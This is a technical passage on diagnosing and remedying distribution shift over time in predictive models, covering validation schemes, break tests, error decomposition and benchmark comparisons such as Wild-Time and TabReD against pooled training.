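The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between blocks. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest choosing the number of blocks by cross-validation. They repeatedly fit the estimator to blocks from half of the training data and check its worst score on blocks from the other half. On the annual reports, this gave about the same results as three fixed blocks. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO could still protect the worst group when the groups were not exactly right. Neither test involved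 a regime too short to fill a block, the case in which the method fails in the two-regime calculation.

### Outside the range of past regimes

Worst-case training protects only against futures that resemble mixtures of the past. Freni and colleagues state that, for squared error, explained variance and regret, the worst result over all mixtures of the training periods equals the worst result in a single training period. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, the guarantees for explained variance and regret also cover new relations between inputs and outcomes that are weighted averages of the old ones. For squared error, the noise must also stay the same.

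In the two-regime example, these results cover any future slope between 0.1 and 0.5. If the slope fell to −0.3, the maximin model would explain −0.07 of the variance, the same as the filter that mistook this new regime for the late one. The pooled slope of 0.42 would explain −0.43, so the smaller maximin slope would still reduce the loss. It does so by keeping forecasts small, and this protection disappears if every past regime had a strong relation. If the two old slopes had been 0.5 and 0.6, the maximin slope would be about 0.5, and at a future slope of −0.3 it would explain −0.55 of the variance.

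## How to tell what kind of change has broken a model

The right remedy for a failed model depends partly on whether old regimes will return, and an analyst can use the historical record to judge how likely that is. The analyst first needs to establish that the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, because a model can also fail if it fit noise or if the new inputs are unlike its training data.

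### Noise or a passing relation

Two hold-out samples can distinguish these failures. One is a random sample of observations from the training years, and the other is every observation after a cutoff date. The analyst fits the model to the remaining data.

A model that has fitted noise does much worse on the random hold-out than on its training data. If an analyst fits 60 useless inputs to 120 observations with a noise variance of 1, the mean squared error is about 0.5 on the training data and 2.0 on the random hold-out. In that case, the usual remedies for overfitting would help. A model that has fitted a temporary relation does about equally well on both and fails only on the later data. In the two-regime example, the pooled slope would score 29% on both the training data and a random hold-out, but −9% on later data that resemble the late regime.

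Shuffled cross-validation hides the second failure. It splits the observations at random into, say, ten parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. Every part contains the same mix of early and late observations, so in the example all ten scores would be close to 29%, and their agreement would look reassuring.

When neighboring observations are nearly identical, shuffling can also hide that a model has fit noise. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses readings taken every second on a Canadian Coast Guard ship. In a random hold-out from such data, most readings come a second before or after a training reading. A random forest explained over 99% of the variance in its training data, but its typical error rose from 10 liters per hour on that data to 114 on a hold-out that preserved time order.

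The problem is also common in medicine. *Breath-Dx* (2026) tests models that screen for diseases with an electronic nose, a set of sensors that analyzes breath. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. On data from a separate period, AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.12 on average, a loss that shuffled cross-validation would not have shown.

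Plotting the explained variance period by period shows where the fit comes from, but each period needs enough observations. In the late regime, the pooled slope's true score is −0.09, and it takes about 340 observations to distinguish that from zero at two standard errors. That is less than six hours of minute-by-minute data, but about 28 years of monthly data. The plot should also include raw errors. Under one scheme in the ship study, nearly every model had negative explained variance, yet the errors in liters per hour were often the smallest of the three schemes tested. Fuel use probably varied less within those validation periods, which made a constant forecast harder to beat.

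### How well validation schemes predict later errors

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, tested eight schemes for estimating a model's error on later data. Each simulated series had 10,000 observations, and each value depended on up to five previous ones. Schnaubelt used the first 80% of each series to fit the model and estimate its error, then compared the estimate with the actual error on the last 20%. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the two over 1,000 series for linear regression, in percentage points of the outcome's variance.

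| What changes | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Rolling origin | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients jump at random | 13.4 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| The average level wanders | 15.2 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 9.9 |

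Blocked cross-validation holds out unbroken stretches of time but trains on data from before and after each stretch. The rolling-origin scheme trains only on the past and tests on everything that follows, repeating this from ten starting points. The scheme in the last column holds out only the latest tenth of the data.

Cross-validation did best when nothing changed or when the coefficients moved in cycles, which brought old conditions back. When the coefficients shrank steadily, shuffled cross-validation understated the later error by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 points for rolling-origin evaluation.

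Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for the simplest case, in which each value depends only on the previous one. If the coefficient is b_old in training and b_new afterward, and there are n training observations, the explained share of the variance is roughly

b_new² − (b_new − b_old)² − (1 − b_old²)/n

This leaves out a correction for changes within the training window. Testing on later data reproduces the middle term, the loss from change, better than cross-validation does, but it leaves fewer observations for training, which inflates the last term. If the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the two losses are equal at 75 observations, and with more observations the loss from change is larger. In the simulations with a 10% decline, cross-validation gave better estimates than the schemes that respect time order below about 2,000 observations, and worse ones above that.

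Schnaubelt also tested the schemes on S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, with models that predicted whether a stock would beat the median return that day. Every scheme overstated accuracy. For a random forest, shuffled cross-validation overstated it by 0.9 percentage points and the rolling origin by 0.2. Accuracy on such tasks is typically around 54%, so 0.9 points is over a fifth of the typical advantage over a coin toss.

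The best way to measure a model's error is not always the best way to choose a model. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, trained neural networks on tables of time-stamped data and tested them on later data. Networks chosen with a random validation sample did better on the test than networks chosen by validating on the latest part of the training years. Validating on the latest data kept those data out of training, where they were most valuable. Networks that predict by looking up similar past cases gained most from the random sample. However, the random sample gave unstable results, and a split by date that kept the newest data in training did about as well with less variation. These results don't show that a random validation sample gives a good estimate of future error.

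### Longer training windows in simulations and colleges

If the model fails on the later hold-out, the next step is to find out whether the inputs changed or their relation to the outcome did. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how each kind of change affects the value of old data. They simulated 50 periods of 5,000 observations, each with 19 inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. They trained logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a yes, on windows that extended further back each time, and tested them on the latest period.

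With no shift, AUC rose slightly at first and then stayed level. With only covariate shift, it also stayed level. With only concept shift, AUC was stable for the shortest windows and then fell steadily as the windows included older data. With both shifts, it also fell, but less.

Covariate shift was harmless in the simulation partly because the outcomes followed a logistic regression, so a fitted logistic regression could be right for any inputs. A model of the wrong shape can fail when the inputs shift, even if the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose the outcome is always the square of the input, and an analyst fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line forecasts 1.33 for an input of 1.5, but the true value is 2.25.

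Yao and colleagues then used records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The models predicted whether a student would re-enroll the following fall. The researchers tested them on the 2021 entrants and trained them on progressively longer windows, from 2020 alone to 2010 through 2020. As the window grew, AUC changed little at some colleges, improved modestly at others, and improved at first and then declined at the rest.

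To explain these patterns, they needed a measure of concept shift that did not rely on the model's errors. They estimated each student's chance of re-enrolling twice, once from the most similar students in the training data and once from the most similar students in the test data, and measured how much the two sets of estimates differed. Because this difference also reflects changes in who enrolls, they removed the part that a random forest could predict from covariate shift. This may have removed some real concept shift too, since both kinds of shift tended to grow as the window lengthened.

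Neither kind of shift had a statistically significant main effect on AUC over the full sample. Yao and colleagues then divided the training sets into thirds by size. In the largest third, concept shift had a clear negative effect (coefficient −0.54, p = 0.003), while covariate shift had small and inconsistent effects. This evidence is weaker than the sample of 1.3 million students might suggest, because every college had the same test year, each college's eleven training windows overlap heavily, and the division into thirds came after the null result for the full sample.

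They found a positive interaction between the two shifts and interpreted it to mean that the shifts compound the damage. In their regression, however, a positive interaction means that concept shift lowers AUC by less when covariate shift is also large. That would match their simulation, where the decline was milder with both shifts.

The effects also differed between groups. In a simulation where the relation changed for only one group, a longer window lowered AUC for that group and raised it for the other, because the older data pulled the coefficients toward the stable group's relation. At the colleges, gaps in AUC between groups defined by gender and minority status tended to be larger when concept shift differed more between those groups. The overall score can therefore stay level while the model gets worse for some people.

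### Splitting a drop in performance

An analyst with some outcomes from the later period can estimate how much of a particular drop each kind of change caused. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the model's errors at inputs that are common in both periods:

1. Train a classifier to tell from the inputs alone whether an observation comes from the earlier or the later period.
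2. Weight each earlier observation by its estimated probability of being later, and each later observation by its probability of being earlier, after adjusting for unequal sample sizes. Both sets now represent the same shared distribution of inputs.
3. Calculate the model's average error in each period, with and without the weights.
4. Attribute the difference between the two weighted errors to the relation, and the remaining differences to the inputs.

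In the two-regime example, the pooled slope's mean squared error is 1.026 in the early regime and 1.102 in the late one. With normally distributed inputs, the method splits the increase as follows:

| Step | Change in error |
|---|---|
| From early inputs to shared inputs, early relation | −0.017 |
| From early to late relation, shared inputs | +0.133 |
| From shared inputs to late inputs, late relation | −0.039 |
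| Total | +0.077 |

The changed relation did all the damage, and the calmer inputs of the late regime hid part of it. But the size of each part depends on which period's inputs are used to compare the relations. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler split that uses the later period's inputs, which would attribute 0.096 to the changed relation. Using the early inputs would give 0.384, so the sign is more reliable here than the exact share.

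Cai and colleagues show how the split can guide the choice of remedy. In one test, a model that predicted employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland. The split pointed to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained a model mostly on people aged 25 or under and applied it to all ages. The split pointed to inputs that were present but underrepresented in the training data, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, they had to add data on older people, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

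A fix aimed at the wrong kind of change can do as much harm as good. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network to produce similar internal features for old and new satellite images. The method reduced the loss from changed features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and land use, so the network did no better overall than one trained on pooled data.

Other methods look for more specific causes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for subgroups with large losses, and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of inputs whose effects need updating to recover the lost performance. For credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests first for changes in the mix of borrowers and then for covariate shift, and attributes any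 remaining deterioration to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Any input change that the first two steps miss would count as concept shift.

The evidence on which cause dominates is clearer for differences between places than for changes over time. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method of Cai and colleagues to census and traffic data. In over 80% of the 169 pairs of training and test populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for most of the drop. But these pairs mainly compared different states or cities. In the paper's featured comparison over time, a model trained on 2010 data predicted public health insurance coverage in 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and a change in the relation accounted for only 13% of that drop.

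The cause of a drop in accuracy also affects whether test scores on the original data can guide the choice of model. Liu and colleagues compared thousands of model configurations on original and new data. In the comparison over time, accuracy on the original data explained 75% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. For traffic accidents in California and Oregon, where a change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for most of the drop, it explained only 4%.

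When the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, adding a missing input may be the easiest fix. When a model of Californian incomes was applied to Puerto Rico, adding people's ability to speak English cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. If no such input is available, the analyst has to decide whether the old relation is likely to return.

### Drift, breaks and returning regimes

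A matrix of test scores helps identify the kind of change. The analyst divides the record into periods, fits a separate model to each, and tests every model on every later period. The matrix has a row for each training period and a column for each test period. The table shows the first row, which gives the excess error of the model from period 1, for four kinds of change. The input variance is 1, and sampling error is negligible.

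| Kind of change | Slopes in periods 1–5 | Excess error in periods 1–5 | Favored remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | Exponential decay or a rolling window |
| Single break | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.16, 0.16 | Mostly data since the break |
| Returning regime | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0, 0.16, 0, 0.16, 0 | A regime model, if it can recognize the regime in time |
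| No order | 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 0.09, 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 | Pooling, or worst-period training if bad periods are very costly |

In the full matrix of errors by training and test period, drift makes errors grow with distance from the diagonal, where the two periods are the same. A break produces two blocks of low error, one where both periods come before the break and one where both come after. A returning regime produces low errors far from the diagonal, because models trained on old periods work again.

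Real matrices are harder to read. A turbulent period raises the errors in its whole column, so the analyst should subtract the error of a model trained on that same period, as Thomas and colleagues did with web text. That model has to be tested on data held out from its training period. Holzinger and Colletti hold out 30% of each period for this purpose and test on all the data from later periods. They train each model on all periods up to a given date, but training a separate model on each period makes a returning regime easier to see, because no row mixes several relations.

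The matrix also contains less evidence than its size suggests. Ten periods give 45 tests on later periods but only ten estimated relations, so one unusual period affects nine of the tests. And a matrix that ends soon after a break can't show whether the old regime will return.

### Testing for a break

Small differences in the matrix may be due to chance. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, checks whether two periods have the same regression coefficients. It compares the squared errors of one pooled regression with those of two separate ones:

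F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n₁ + n₂ − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the pooled regression, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate regressions, k is the number of coefficients, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations. If nothing has changed, F averages about 1. With 100 observations from each regime of the two-regime example, F would average about 14, well above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5% level.

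The test requires a break date chosen in advance. An analyst who looks for the most suspicious date and then tests it will find too many breaks. Later tests calculate the statistic for every plausible date and compare the largest value with a higher threshold, nearly 9 for a single coefficient. Other methods estimate the dates of several breaks at once.

The Chow test also assumes that the noise variance is the same in both periods. Suppose the slope never changes, but the analyst compares 300 calm observations with 30 from a crisis in which the noise variance is four times as high. The test then gives a false positive about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Estimating the variance separately for each period largely fixes this.

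Another common check, the CUSUM test, adds up a model's forecast errors over time and signals a break if the sum moves too far from zero. It would miss the break in the two-regime example. The input averages zero, so the errors still average zero after the slope changes, and only their size increases. A version that adds up squared errors can detect the larger errors, but it also reacts to a change in noise alone.

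In very large samples, even trivial breaks are statistically significant. With 300,000 observations on each side and an input variance of 1, a slope change of 0.01 gives an F-statistic of about 16, yet pooling the two periods adds only 0.000025 to the mean squared error. In small samples, as Pesaran and Timmermann showed, keeping some data from before a real break can improve forecasts. The size of the change therefore matters more for the choice of remedy than its statistical significance.

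The Chow test can also compare periods that aren't adjacent. If the first and third periods have similar coefficients and the second differs from both, the old regime may have returned. But with 100 observations in each period and input and noise variances of 1, the test would miss a slope difference of 0.2 about 70% of the time. The analyst should therefore look at the range of differences consistent with the data, which here extends about 0.28 on either side of the estimate.

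## Do the remedies beat pooled training on real data

Knowing how a relation changed can suggest a remedy, but only a test on later data shows whether the remedy beats pooled training. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared pooled training with twelve other methods on six prediction tasks drawn from dated records, which many later studies reuse. They trained models on the earlier years and tested them on the later ones. One of the methods, Group DRO, gives more weight to the periods with the highest losses.

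One task is to predict gender from the yearbook portraits mentioned earlier, and another is to classify land use from satellite images. Two use hospital records to predict in-hospital mortality and readmission within 15 days. The others sort news headlines and the titles of papers on the preprint server arXiv into categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for mortality, where the score is AUC times 100.

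| Task | Pooled, training years | Pooled, later years | Group DRO, later years | Pooled, worst later period | Group DRO, worst later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 36.6 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 53.1 |
| Hospital mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 65.8 | 71.4 |
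| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| arXiv categories | 53.8 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 37.2 |

Pooled training's score fell by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of its original score. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 20%. On five tasks, adding data from the later years to the training set recovered most of the loss, which confirms that the change over time caused it. On readmissions, adding later data lowered the score further, from 61.3 to 57.2, so the drop on this task may have another cause.

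Group DRO trailed pooled training on five of the six tasks. It is meant to improve performance in the worst period, but it trailed there too on the same five tasks. The best method varied by task, and Yao and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently more robust than pooled training.

### How far the Wild-Time result can be trusted

Yao and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points. On hospital mortality, the standard deviation of scores between runs was 9.0 points for pooled training and 4.7 for Group DRO. Group DRO's average was 4.0 points higher, but that difference has a standard error of about 5.9 points, so it could easily be luck. Group DRO trailed pooled training by 10.2 points on satellite images and 6.9 on arXiv titles, and both gaps are at least ten times their standard errors.

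Much of those two deficits is unrelated to change over time. Group DRO was already 11.5 points behind pooled training on held-out satellite images from the training years, so it lost fewer points than pooled training did on later years. On arXiv titles, it was 4.0 points behind in the training years, more than half of its later deficit.

Incremental training probably doesn't explain Group DRO's deficit. According to the main text, Yao and colleagues trained Group DRO and similar methods incrementally, one period after another, while a pooled model learns from all years at once. According to the appendix, however, they did this only in a second evaluation, where they updated the models every period. For the results in the table, the appendix describes random draws from the whole training set.

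The choice of groups is a more likely cause. The groups were overlapping windows of consecutive periods, and Group DRO sampled each window equally often, regardless of how many examples it contained. By the appendix's counts, 74% of the satellite training images are from 2010 to 2012. If every set of three consecutive training years formed a window, those years would supply only 28% of Group DRO's draws. Training lasted 3,000 steps of 64 images, so Group DRO would have drawn the average image from those years less than once, while pooled training drew it about 2.5 times.

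Group DRO's results depended on how the time windows were drawn. Switching from overlapping to separate windows raised its accuracy on satellite images from 43.9% to 48.7%. Its accuracy in the worst year rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, almost level with pooled training's 46.0%. But the switch also lowered its mortality score from 76.9 to 72.8, which erased its only lead. On yearbook portraits, shortening the windows from five years to four lowered its score by more than four points. None of these windows corresponds to a known regime, and a window that mixes regimes can hide the one where the model does badly. The hospital records are even less suitable for this method, because they give dates only in three-year blocks and the training data contain just two blocks.

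Yao and colleagues considered split dates that left between 40% and 80% of the record for training, and kept the one at which pooled training's accuracy dropped most. An analyst who splits the record at an arbitrary date should therefore expect a smaller drop than the table shows. The choice also favored any method that did badly at different split dates than pooled training did. The remedies still didn't consistently beat pooled training, and this finding is more convincing because the split date put pooled training at a disadvantage.

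The choice of tasks had the opposite effect. Yao and colleagues wanted gradual shifts, so they left out a drug-discovery dataset with a sudden change. They also left out a rainfall dataset on which performance fell little over time. Gradual drift is hard for worst-period training because it can move future data outside the range of past periods, where the method's guarantees no longer hold. Wild-Time is therefore weak evidence about regimes that return.

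Tuning may also have limited the remedies' performance. Yao and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on random held-out samples from the training years, which can't show whether a setting helps on later data. They also used the same default strength for some penalties on nearly every task.

Discounting did better than Group DRO on arXiv titles. Fine-tuning, which here means training the same model on each new year in turn, reached 50.3% on the later years, against 45.9% for pooled training, and 48.2% against 44.1% in the worst year, but it lost 2.4 points on the training years. The advantage also appeared with two other language models. On satellite images, however, fine-tuning did about ten points worse than pooled training.

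Even the gain on arXiv titles does not show that the old titles were harmful. The pooled model's 6,000 training steps covered less than 40% of the million titles, so training on old titles left fewer steps for recent ones, as in the experiments with web text.

### Retests of the Wild-Time tasks

Later results on the yearbook portraits suggest that tuning a pooled model's settings can gain as much as using a special method. The best of the 13 methods in Wild-Time, which averages a network's parameters over the last part of training, reached 84.3%. The standard search over settings in the HyperTime experiments reached 83.9%, though the two experiments may have used different networks.

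On this task, RIDER's weights improved pooled training by 3.1 points, only half the standard deviation of 6.2 points that Yao and colleagues found between training runs. For Group DRO, *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* reports similar performance with and without the weights.

A drop in accuracy can also mean that the later examples are harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* returns to the yearbook and satellite tasks with measures meant to separate a model's adaptation from the difficulty of the data. This matters especially for worst-period scores. If one year's photographs are blurred, every method may do worst on that year, and comparing those scores would then be of little use in judging which method handles change best.

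### Business tables split by date

Wild-Time contains pictures, text and medical codes, but many business forecasts use tables with hundreds of columns. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight such tables for tasks that include predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. They split each table by date, tuned most models extensively and averaged the results over 15 random starting points.

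In tests on real data, neither CORAL nor deep feature reweighting (DFR) improved on a pooled neural network overall. CORAL divides the training data into nine periods and penalizes differences between them in the averages and correlations of the network's internal features. DFR keeps the pooled network but retrains its last layer on the latest 20% of the training data, which is a mild form of discounting. DFR's largest gain was on house prices, where its error was 0.6% lower than the pooled network's and CORAL's was 5% higher. On most of the other tables, the differences were a fraction of a percent.

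Switching to a different pooled model made a larger difference than the remedies did. On temperature forecasts, XGBoost, which adds up small decision trees that each correct the previous trees' errors, had a 5% lower error than the plain network. On a table of discount offers, the plain network's AUC was 0.602 and XGBoost's was 0.576, while the two remedies changed the network's AUC by about 0.001 at most. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), which tests robust training on the same tables, labels the shift in the discount table "extreme".

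The choice of validation data also mattered more than these remedies did. On the TabReD tables, Cai and Ye used a validation split that kept the newest data in training, which improved eleven models by 2.2% on average. Encoding the date as a trend and several cycles, and adding that as an input, improved performance by another 0.5% in the three networks they used to compare such encodings.

The same researchers then used dates more thoroughly. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) let a network shift, stretch and reshape each input according to the date. A high salary in one year may be average ten years later, and the adjustment lets the network treat equally high salaries alike even though the amounts differ. They report an average gain of about 2.1% over the same network without the adjustment. This is the most encouraging result on these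 tables for modeling change over time, but it comes from the method's developers. The gain is also no larger than the gain from choosing better validation data, so both models need the same validation scheme for a fair comparison.

*Beyond IID* (June 2026), a larger successor to TabReD, compares eleven models on 142 tables, some of them split by date. For each table split by date, the researchers moved the split date back several times. At each split date, they trained on all earlier data and tested on the period that followed, choosing its length to suit the application. They tuned each traditional model with 25 random settings and used blocks of time as validation folds.

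The benchmark also includes foundation models for tables, which are pretrained networks of the same type as Drift-Resilient TabPFN. They did worse than tuned traditional models on date-split tables, but this seems to be due to table size rather than change over time. The date-split tables were larger: 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and the foundation models did poorly on large tables of any kind. After the researchers accounted for size, the effect of splitting by date was no longer statistically significant.

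*Beyond IID* has a good design for testing the remedies, but all eleven models it tested were variants of pooled training. Its results therefore show which pooled models a remedy has to beat, but not whether any remedy beats them.

### Robust training with groups other than dates

Pooled training does worse than the remedies when the feature whose relation to the outcome will change is identified in the training data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this for text classifiers. Suppose 60% of the training notes from one hospital mention drug abuse, compared with 20% from another. A classifier can learn to recognize the first hospital's abbreviations and treat them as evidence of drug abuse. If that hospital later selects notes differently and its share falls to 20%, the classifier will raise too many false alarms there.

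The toolkit can create such shifts at any strength, and it includes pooled training, Group DRO and 17 other algorithms. Tan and colleagues found that pooled training was vulnerable to these shifts. They also found that a simple remedy, resampling the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label, remained highly competitive. Analysts can resample this way here because they know the source of every training note. With time-ordered data, they know the date but often not the relevant regime, and they can't balance the training data against a regime that hasn't occurred yet.

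*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives average and worst-group scores for five tables whose groups are parts of the population. These are the five-table averages for models trained without a robust objective:

| Model | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
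| TabICL, a foundation model | 73.6 | 47.5 |

Replacing the plain network with TabICL raised the worst-group score by 2.9 points and the average by 1.4. A robust method that beats only the plain network may therefore have gained no more than a better pooled model would. But even TabICL's worst-group score was 26 points below its average, so better pooled models don't remove the problem that robust training addresses. They can also lower the worst-group score, which on a table of bank customers was 33.9 for XGBoost and 42.0 for the plain network.

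Theory gives some reason to expect robust training to do better than pooled training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds for both, and a shift raises the bound less for robust methods than for pooled training. However, the pooled model's actual error on a given dataset may be far below its bound.

### What a fair comparison needs

The remedy and the pooled model should have the same data, including any dates, recent outcomes or inputs from the test period. Otherwise, the remedy's gain may come from the extra information rather than the method. After choosing the settings, the analyst should also refit both models on all data up to the split date, so that neither misses the most recent observations.

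Each method should also get the same tuning budget. If the scores of different settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 25 random settings will score about 2 points above the average on validation data. If the validation data are a good guide to the test, a remedy tuned this way could beat an untuned pooled model by up to 2 points even if the two methods were equally good. The budget should cover everything the analyst adjusts, including the boundaries between groups, which the analyst should choose without looking at the test years.

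The rule for choosing settings should also match the goal. If the goal is a good score in the worst period, the analyst should choose settings for both the robust and the pooled model by their score in the worst validation period. Choosing the robust model this way but the pooled model by its average score would mix the effect of the training method with that of the selection rule.

Several split dates are necessary because repeated training runs on one test period do not show how much a remedy's advantage varies between periods. Suppose the advantage has a standard deviation of 3 points between periods and 1 point between training runs. After 15 runs on a single test period, the standard error due to variation between runs is about 0.3 points. But the result for that period may still differ from the long-run advantage by 3 points or more, and further runs cannot reduce that uncertainty.

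A smaller advantage takes more periods to detect. If the true advantage averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of 3 points across independent periods, a test at the usual 5% level needs about 70 periods to detect it with 80% probability. With the same variation, an average advantage of 3 points would take about ten. These numbers assume that both methods are tested on the same periods.

Few datasets contain that many independent periods. The yearbook test covers 43 years, but if a method's advantage in one year has a correlation of 0.8 with its advantage in the next, and the correlation fades steadily as the years get further apart, those years are equivalent to only about five independent ones. Moving the split date back does not solve this if the test periods overlap or the same few regimes keep appearing. The test on industry returns includes only three recessions, and a method no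 better than its rival would beat it in all three one time in eight.

Testing many methods increases the risk that one wins by luck. If twelve methods are each as good as pooled training, and their results are independent, there is a 32% chance that at least one of them beats it in all five test periods. Researchers should therefore confirm the winner on periods or datasets that they did not use to select it.

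Worst-period scores need more careful interpretation than averages, because each depends on a single period and tends to fall as the test covers more periods. If a model's scores vary around a constant average with a standard deviation of 3 points, its worst score will be about 1.7 points below the average in a test of two periods and 4.6 points below it in a test of ten. The worst of 43 later years in a yearbook test therefore reflects much worse luck than the worst of two later blocks in a hospital test.

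Unrelated datasets can supply more independent periods, but only if they do not all cover the same shock. Twenty datasets that end in spring 2020 would mostly test how well each method handled the start of the pandemic.
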